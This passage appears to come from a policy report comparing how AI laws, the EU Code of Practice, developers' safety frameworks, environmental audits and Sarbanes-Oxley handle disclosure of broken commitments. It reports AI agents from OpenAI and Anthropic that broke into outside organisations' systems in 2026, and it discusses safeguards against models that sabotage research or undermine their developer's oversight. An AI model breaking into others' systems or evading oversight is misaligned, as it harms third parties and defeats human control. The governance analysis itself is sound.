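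A second Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also proposed outside audits of large frontier developers. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring the proposal back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

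The clearest precedent is an older proposal, a draft of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Besides the annual compliance statement described earlier, the draft would have let a developer determine before training that a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" because it would not have a hazardous capability. The developer would have certified the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an error in good faith could have stayed in compliance by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until it met the other requirements. The exemption combined a certificate with a reward for correcting it, but the certificate concerned what a model could do rather than whether the company had followed its rules. Later versions of the bill dropped the exemption.

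President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so ignoring the auditor would not break any law.

### Do auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them?

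The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire approved private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as a frontier developer in Illinois will.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would make the auditors more honest. With the regulator's cooperation, they randomly put 233 of 473 factories into a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the usual one. The reform had four parts:

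- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory no longer paid them.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same factories soon afterwards.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditing in the usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that let a factory pass.

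Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both systems, so the reform hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors. In response, factories in the reformed system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

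The experiment is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect can give false reports on a large scale, even when a regulator reads them. It also casts doubt on the Illinois safeguards, because banning auditors from owning shares in the client or charging fees that depend on the result would not remove their fear of losing next year's contract. The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the factories received all the parts together. Assigning auditors at random without repeat checks might have achieved much less.

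There are good reasons not to apply the Gujarat numbers directly to AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again within days, but nobody can recheck a judgement about whether a developer's testing was "appropriate" in the same way. The skipped power-grid evaluation is closer to the Gujarat case, since a second auditor could check whether the result exists. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, whereas only a handful of developers will need audits in Illinois. A regulator could still assign auditors at random, but would struggle to compare their accuracy with so few developers. A small pool of qualified audit firms would also make conflicts of interest harder to avoid.

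Auditors of frontier developers may behave better than those in Gujarat. Illinois requires them to sign reports that journalists and rival experts will read, and a firm caught hiding a serious failure could lose its other clients. But publication deters an auditor from misreporting only if someone can discover that the report is wrong, and most of the evidence will remain inside the developer.

The FRONTIER Act would apply part of the Gujarat remedy to its licensed assessments. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the technicians' repeat measurements. An IVO could lose its licence for knowingly making a material misrepresentation. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.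 This exception gives IVOs a reason to report problems, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

However, the developer would still choose and pay the IVO, and the annual compliance audit would have none of these extra checks. The simplest improvement to both the bill and SB 315 would be for the government to assign the auditor and pay it with fees collected from developers. Both texts already require developers to pay registration fees to the agency in charge, so it would have a way to collect the money.

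## The European Union's code of practice: reporting departures from a safety framework

Developers that sign the European Union (EU)'s voluntary code of practice agree to look for broken commitments themselves at least once a year, whereas Illinois will require developers to hire an outsider to do this. Signatories also agree to record each broken commitment and the reason for it, but they have to send that record to a regulator only if the regulator asks for it.

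### The code, the law behind it and the companies that signed

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Kodama and Chen explain that these duties start at 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and apply to any company with such a model deployed in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can waive the duties.

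The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of a frontier AI framework. A signatory must define measurable capability levels for the main risks, such as cyberattacks, and run state-of-the-art evaluations regardless of what it commits to in its framework. A vague framework therefore helps a signatory less than it helps a developer in California.

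Article 55 reserves the formal presumption of conformity with the Act for companies that meet official European standards, and the chapter says that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's effect when it writes that following it brings a "presumption of conformity".

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The list overstates how many companies have duties under the safety chapter, because a company with no systemic-risk model, and no plan to build one, may still sign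 it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### The framework assessment

A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it puts the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to the framework "has been or will be materially undermined". The chapter's examples of such grounds are a foreseeable change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a change in a model's risks. The examples don't include discovering that staff skipped a test, so a signatory that discovered this would have to decide whether the general wording covered it.

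The assessment treats adequacy and adherence separately. For adequacy, the signatory considers whether its framework suits the risks of its models, both now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must cover:

- any instances of non-adherence since the last assessment, and the reasons for them;
- any measures it needs to take to ensure continued adherence;
- a remediation plan, if either of these points to a risk of future non-adherence.

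The words "any instances" contain no materiality test, so a signatory has to record lapses that a New York bank could leave out of its annual filing. A signatory could argue for a narrower reading, because the chapter calls for an "appropriate" assessment and defines that word as suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk. Under that reading, it could reasonably leave out the misfiling of a test result, but it could hardly justify leaving out the fact that a result was missing.

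Suppose the hypothetical developer that skipped the power-grid evaluation had signed the Code. Its next assessment would have to record that it released the third model without the test because the team ran short of time. The developer would probably also need a remediation plan, since another deadline could lead it to skip a test again. But if it had since changed its release software to block any model with a missing result, it could reasonably conclude that this risk was gone and write no plan.

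The remediation plan covers future adherence, so it need not include running the missing test on the third model. Other commitments probably require that test, because a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which would help the developer if the third model was a light revision of one that had passed.

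### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of approving it internally. The chapter does not require the signatory to send the framework assessment. An update must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, so a developer that rewrote its release procedure because of the skipped evaluation should give that reason in the changelog. If managers only told the team to be more careful, and did not change the framework, the developer would have no update to send.

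The lapse is more likely to show in the Model Report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time a model goes on the market. The code requires much more detail in this report than California does in a transparency report. The Model Report must contain a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who compared the invented developer's four reports would have a good chance of noticing that one had no power-grid result.

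The developer must also update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. If the justification relied on the power-grid evaluation, the employee's discovery in November would be such a ground, and the changelog would have to explain why the report changed. This update is the closest the chapter comes to a disclosure of noncompliance. However, the developer decides whether the justification has been undermined, and the chapter's only deadline for finishing the update is "a reasonable amount of time".

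Incident reports can also reveal a lapse. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, its developer might therefore have to report the break-in in the EU, even though California's law does not require a report. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause, including any failure of the developer's safeguards. Under the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers somewhat more willing to report.

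Signatories must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. The chapter's glossary defines mitigation to include the framework commitment, so this duty appears to cover the framework assessment.

The table compares the chapter with New York's two-way filing for financial companies.

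| | New York's cybersecurity rule | EU Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Does an officer certify compliance? | Yes, unless the company discloses noncompliance | No |
| Which failures count? | Material ones | Any instance of non-adherence |
| When does the regulator learn of them? | Every April | When a framework update, Model Report or incident report reveals them, or when the AI Office asks |
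| Is a remediation plan required? | Yes, or confirmation that the company has fixed the failure | Only if there is a risk of future non-adherence |
| Does the public see the filing? | No | No, though signatories publish summaries of frameworks and Model Reports where managing the risks requires it |

The chapter assigns someone in the company, such as a head of internal audit, responsibility for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the company's risk processes are adequate. That assurance need not cover whether staff followed the processes. The chapter mentions a board approving the framework assessment only as an example of what a smaller company might do.

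### Declining to sign

Article 55 binds a developer whether or not it signs the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with those in the Code. The guidelines warn that developers that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

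A gap analysis compares one set of safety measures with another, so it would not necessarily reveal broken commitments. A developer could match the Code on paper and still have skipped an evaluation. A developer that declines to sign avoids the duty to search for its own lapses and record the reasons. It stays in the regulator's view, whereas a company that arranges its affairs to fall outside a filing rule might not. Instead of providing a fixed set of documents, it faces questions it can't predict. It also loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

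Meta's refusal to sign the Code is poor evidence that developers stay out for this reason. In July 2025 the company objected to the Code as a whole, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A developer could also sign the Code and then neglect to assess its framework. The grounds for fining a developer, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, include infringing the Act but not breaking the Code. The signatory could no longer use the Code as proof of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show that it had infringed Article 55. California's law is stricter, since a developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute.

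### The Commission's powers and fines

Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models itself and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is also building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on developers' results, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

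The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for developers with turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". In practice this is close to a reasonable-inquiry standard.

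Supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" is a separate ground for a fine. This clearly covers answers to the Commission's formal requests. The Commission could argue that it also covers a misleading Model Report, because the clause does not expressly limit the quoted words to such answers.

Good faith and cooperation have a less certain effect on fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the size of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and on proportionality. The Commission must also consider commitments the developer made in a code of practice. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that signatories were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny, though a signatory that broke its commitments might not deserve a smaller fine for having made them. Article 99 of the Act, which governs fines on most other companies, lists cooperation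 and whether the company reported the infringement itself. Article 101 mentions neither, so a developer deciding whether to report a lapse voluntarily can't know whether or how much doing so would reduce its fine.

The Act offers a clearer reward later in a case. If the Commission believes a model poses a serious systemic risk, the developer can propose commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles an enforceable remediation plan approved by the regulator, but a developer can obtain it without reporting the problem first.

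EU law might also limit regulators' power to make a company admit noncompliance. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand existing documents but could not force a company to give answers that admitted an infringement. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the EU would find it hard to copy New York's disclosure of noncompliance. The AI Office could, with less legal risk, ask all signatories for their latest framework assessments, because the Code already requires them to write these. Doing so every year would give the AI Office much of what the New York filing provides.

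### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which was a Saturday. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

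Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers questioned, and that the Commission was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that they had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Early disclosure evidently did not spare either company a formal request, though it may still affect what the Commission does next.

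According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The answers would cover much of what a disclosure with a remediation plan contains. But because the questions are about known incidents, the answers would not necessarily reveal a skipped test that hurt nobody.

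The companies may have a defence in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this puts testing outside the Act's scope. The argument is weaker for a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it. It would not help the invented developer, because it released its untested model to customers.

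The Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers by early December 2026. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company proves compliance could harm the company more than a fine would.

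The AI Office also has an anonymous whistleblower tool, which the employee who found the missing result could use. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain about suspected infringements of Article 55, but they would rarely know about a skipped test. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover these duties.

Uuk reports that three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' "self-declarations". They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. The complaint is fair, and oversight of broken commitments is even weaker, because a signatory's declaration stays internal until the AI Office asks to see it.

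## What developers have disclosed about their own lapses

In October 2024, before any law required frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had failed to follow its own. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread the document.

### How Anthropic handles reports of noncompliance

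Anthropic's voluntary framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. It lets employees report a possible breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must also receive it.

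Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of each report and its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a "material safety risk", Anthropic must notify the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public but does not have to. If the employee who found the missing power-grid result worked at Anthropic and reported it, the board should hear about it within a few months, but people outside the company might never learn of it.

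Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already let staff report potential violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic (2026) announced in March that it had added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a potential violation. The informal route should help employees who are unsure what a clause means and don't want to accuse a colleague.

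The officer also approves decisions to release models and makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means, so he may have shaped the decision that an employee is complaining about. He is also an insider, as the role passed from one Anthropic co-founder to another in 2024. As a partial check, Anthropic commits to hiring a third party about once a year to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. That review would not focus on whether Anthropic's safety judgements were right, and Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

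### The four lapses of October 2024

Anthropic found the lapses when it reviewed its first year under the policy.

| The lapse | Anthropic's assessment | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | The extra days produced better evaluations | It clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required | The new tasks were a stronger test | It clarified the clause |
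| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step | The risk of seriously underestimating a model was low | It began tracking these gaps systematically |
| It had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish a required safety margin | The risk was minimal for now, but better predictions might become necessary | It noted the problem in the new policy |

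The lapse involving the safety margin was probably the most important of these. The old policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", so that evaluations would give warning while a dangerous ability was still about a sixfold increase in scale away. Without that margin, a reassuring result is weaker evidence about the next, larger model. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead because its techniques could not produce confident ones. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentioned the other three lapses but not this one, though it linked to the full list.

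Anthropic changed its policy in response to every lapse except the third, where it changed only its practice. A developer that writes its own framework can miss a deadline and then double the time allowed, which a New York bank can't do. The longer interval may still have been sensible, since rushed evaluations can miss what a model is able to do. But Anthropic concluded from its review that its policy needed "more flexibility" as well as better tracking of compliance, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a badly designed rule from a merely inconvenient one.

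Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. If that was right, its officers could probably have certified material compliance under a rule like New York's, and the regulator would have received a certificate with none of the detail in the list Anthropic voluntarily published. However, no outsider confirmed that the risks were minimal, and Anthropic recorded the limitations of its evaluations in an internal report.

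### Reporting deviations since February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, made Anthropic's disclosures more regular but loosened some of its promises. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. It promises either to keep its practices in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. It must also include temporary deviations in the next report and explain how they affected the overall level of risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report.

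This voluntary promise resembles the choice between certifying compliance and disclosing noncompliance. The main differences are that the two executives do not certify that the report lists every deviation, and that the company decides which deviations are "noteworthy". A deviation that Anthropic reports does not breach the promise, since reporting it is one of the two ways to keep the promise.

Anthropic's update log up to 26 May 2026 lists no lapses after the original four. This is weak evidence that there were none, because deviations are now supposed to be disclosed in the Risk Reports. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so departing from the policy would not necessarily violate that law.

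The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the move to version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, was more favourable, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A compliance certificate would not resolve this disagreement, because a company that withdraws a promise before breaking it can truthfully certify that it followed its policy.

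### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research. They are separate from the measures against customer misuse, which OpenAI described at length.

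The dispute concerns a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. According to the adjacent column, which explains the risk, such a model could undermine OpenAI's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

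OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and therefore did not need them. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides:

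- **For the Midas Project's reading**, the safeguards column does not mention autonomy. The framework also gives OpenAI another place to argue that a model lacks it, because lack of autonomy is one of the claims the company can make in a "Safeguards Report". OpenAI could have relied on the same argument, but it would have had to write the report and let its internal Safety Advisory Group judge whether the evidence was sufficient.
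- **For OpenAI's reading**, the column has the heading "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is natural to read each safeguard together with the risk beside it. Another table suggests a misalignment report for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating. That passage would still have a purpose on the Midas Project's reading, though, because it also covers models with a High rating in biology.

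Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The best evidence that they were ambiguous is an April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only alongside long-range autonomy. The commentary was written ten months before the dispute and called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so there is little reason to think it was meant to help the company. The documents were ambiguous, though the Midas Project's reading fits the table somewhat better.

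OpenAI's defence also depends on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not firmly establish. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluation for this capability and had used substitutes. The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, which the company thought suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, but it solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It applied the High cybersecurity rating because it could not rule that capability out, but since it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, it did not apply the misalignment safeguards.

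The interpretation matters because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing it had them.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may never settle what this part of the framework meant.

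### How a certificate would have changed the dispute

If OpenAI had to file for 2026 under a rule like New York's, its officers would have to decide whether the framework had required the safeguards, and keep documents to support their answer.

OpenAI had already published its interpretation, so the certificate would not have revealed it. But the company would have needed a fuller record of how it reached that interpretation. An outsider cannot tell from "recently realized" whether staff noticed the ambiguity before or after they decided to go without the safeguards. A regulator could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, the test results on autonomy and any earlier document in which staff had read the clause more strictly. The certificate would matter more for a company that never publishes its interpretation, because the company's officers would at least have to choose one and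 be ready to defend it.

Even so, OpenAI's officers might well have certified compliance. If they honestly believed the narrower reading, they would not have signed a statement they knew to be false. Under a reasonable-inquiry standard, they could cite the expert group's review and the ambiguity in the text. New York's requirement for documents that "demonstrate" compliance would be harder to meet, because OpenAI lacked a robust test for the ability its argument depended on. Under strict liability, the result would depend mostly on how a court read the table. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a state could argue for treating frameworks the same way, but SB 53's framework section contains no such rule.

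The regulator might also never learn that compliance was in question, because New York's rule lets a company that certifies keep its reasoning in its own records unless the Department asks for it. A better form for frontier developers would require certifying officers to list any disputed interpretation their answer depends on. OpenAI could then have certified compliance while telling the regulator that its answer assumed the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

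Employees can challenge an interpretation sooner. OpenAI promises to investigate possible noncompliance with its framework and take corrective action if it substantiates a report. Unlike Anthropic's policy, this clause includes no commitment to update the board regularly on such reports.

A developer can also avoid the problem by doing the work when it is unsure whether a requirement applies. In the same week as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a research capability that would have required a written case about misalignment. It admitted that ruling out that capability was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had committed to do. Officers who have such a report do not have to defend a narrow reading of the requirement, though the report does not prove that the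 model is safe.

### Why an incident report does not answer the compliance question

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These were disclosures of incidents, and to disclose noncompliance a company would also have to say whether it had broken a commitment in its framework.

An incident can happen even when a developer does everything it promised, perhaps because the promised safeguards were too weak. A developer can also violate its framework without causing an incident, as Anthropic did when it finished its evaluations three days late.

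Anthropic's short summary of the three incidents it reported on 30 July describes unauthorised access and plans for an independent review, but does not address whether the company had breached its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its later post on the model Astra, OpenAI said that its framework had guided it through earlier changes in capability, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet strengthened security controls. A developer can strengthen its controls after an incident without admitting that the old ones violated its framework.

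Outsiders asked whether OpenAI had complied with its own framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved in OpenAI's July incident appeared to him to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If Calvin was right, and OpenAI had continued developing the model without those safeguards, the company would have broken its framework whether or not the model had attacked anyone. The threshold depends on what the model could do, so the damage to Hugging Face can't settle whether the model met it.

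In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) made a different criticism, that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure. That may have been careless, but it would be noncompliance only if OpenAI had committed to such a check in its framework.

OpenAI disclosed the July incident voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company later asked California to add rules to SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to monitor for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would fill part of the gap in California's incident reporting. As The Next Web describes it, however,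 the proposal would not require a developer to state whether it had followed its framework.

### Lapses that remain hidden

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often developers break their commitments. Anthropic disclosed lapses that it considered minor, but this doesn't show whether it also had serious ones that it didn't disclose. Developers that have published no such list may have followed their frameworks, never checked whether they did, or decided not to disclose what they found.

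Anthropic's 2024 list is also a poor guide to what developers will do now. When the company published it, no frontier AI law penalized breaking the policy. A large developer that publishes a similar list about its SB 53 framework today gives the Attorney General evidence for a penalty. This may discourage disclosure, although Anthropic's log shows no further lapses even in the fourteen months before SB 53 took effect. Environmental regulators have much longer experience with companies that report their own violations, which a later section examines.

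Outsiders are also more likely to find possible lapses at companies that publish more. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and a detailed system card.

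## Sarbanes-Oxley: officers certify and report material weaknesses

For about twenty years, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required companies that sell shares to the US public to report weaknesses in their own controls. Congress passed the Act in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, enforces most of it. Companies' reports have let researchers compare what companies admitted with what later came to light, but no comparable record exists for AI developers.

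### What the officers sign

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer each to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about every material weakness in the controls over those accounts, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

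The words "to their knowledge" protect an officer whose subordinates deceived her. But she also certifies that she has evaluated the company's disclosure controls, which are the procedures for getting important information to the people who write its reports. That statement is false if she never asked about the controls.

Section 404 concerns internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Management and the auditor have to document, test and publicly report on these controls each year, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains. Smaller companies need only management's report.

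| | Section 302 | Section 404 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Management, plus the outside auditor at larger companies | Chief executive and chief financial officer |
| When | Every annual and quarterly report | Once a year | Every report that contains financial statements |
| Statement | The report is accurate to the officer's knowledge; the officers have evaluated the disclosure controls | Whether financial controls were effective at the end of the year | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances |
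| If false | Civil action by the SEC, and possibly lawsuits by investors | The same | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was willful |

Under section 906, prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report did not meet the section's requirements, even for the lower penalty. Knowledge is difficult to prove when an executive works through subordinates. In 2005, a jury acquitted the first chief executive tried under this section, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, even though former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified that he knew about the fraud.

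### How an officer can certify and still report a weakness

A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. If a company has even one at the end of its financial year, management cannot call the controls effective, but the officers can still truthfully sign both certificates.

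Suppose a company lets one employee both add suppliers and pay them. That is probably a material weakness, because the employee could invent a supplier and steal a large sum. The finance team discovers the flaw in December, checks every payment from that year and finds no theft. The accounts are correct, so the officers certify them, but the same annual report states that the controls were ineffective.

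New York's cybersecurity rule does not allow this combination, because a bank with one material failure can't certify compliance for that year. Sarbanes-Oxley allows it because the law requires separate assessments of the report's accuracy and of the controls that produced it, so a company with weak controls can still file an accurate report.

A material weakness also need not have caused any harm. If a rule like section 404 covered AI safety, the hypothetical developer that skipped the power-grid evaluation would have to report that its release process allowed a model to ship without a test result. It would have to report the same flaw even if staff had happened to run every test.

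The annual control report is also less demanding because it describes the controls on the last day of the financial year. Under a similar rule, a developer that repaired its release process in December could call it effective, even if it had been broken since January. New York's regulator rejected that approach and made banks report on the whole year.

### Most companies that restated their accounts had reported no weakness

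A company that discovers a material error in its published accounts must restate them. A restatement often reveals that the company's controls were weak when it made the error, so researchers can look back at what it reported at the time.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their financial statements to correct errors traceable to existing control weaknesses. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. The other companies and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective.

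Some of these companies may have honestly missed a weakness that became obvious only after the error. Incentives seem to have mattered too. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Companies with new managers or a new auditor were more likely to report one, perhaps because newcomers can blame it on their predecessors.

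A smaller study, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, had similar findings. It compared 56 companies that disclosed material weaknesses for 2004 only in amended reports with 344 that disclosed them in their original reports. It found that the late reporters tended to be larger and to buy relatively more non-audit services from their auditors.

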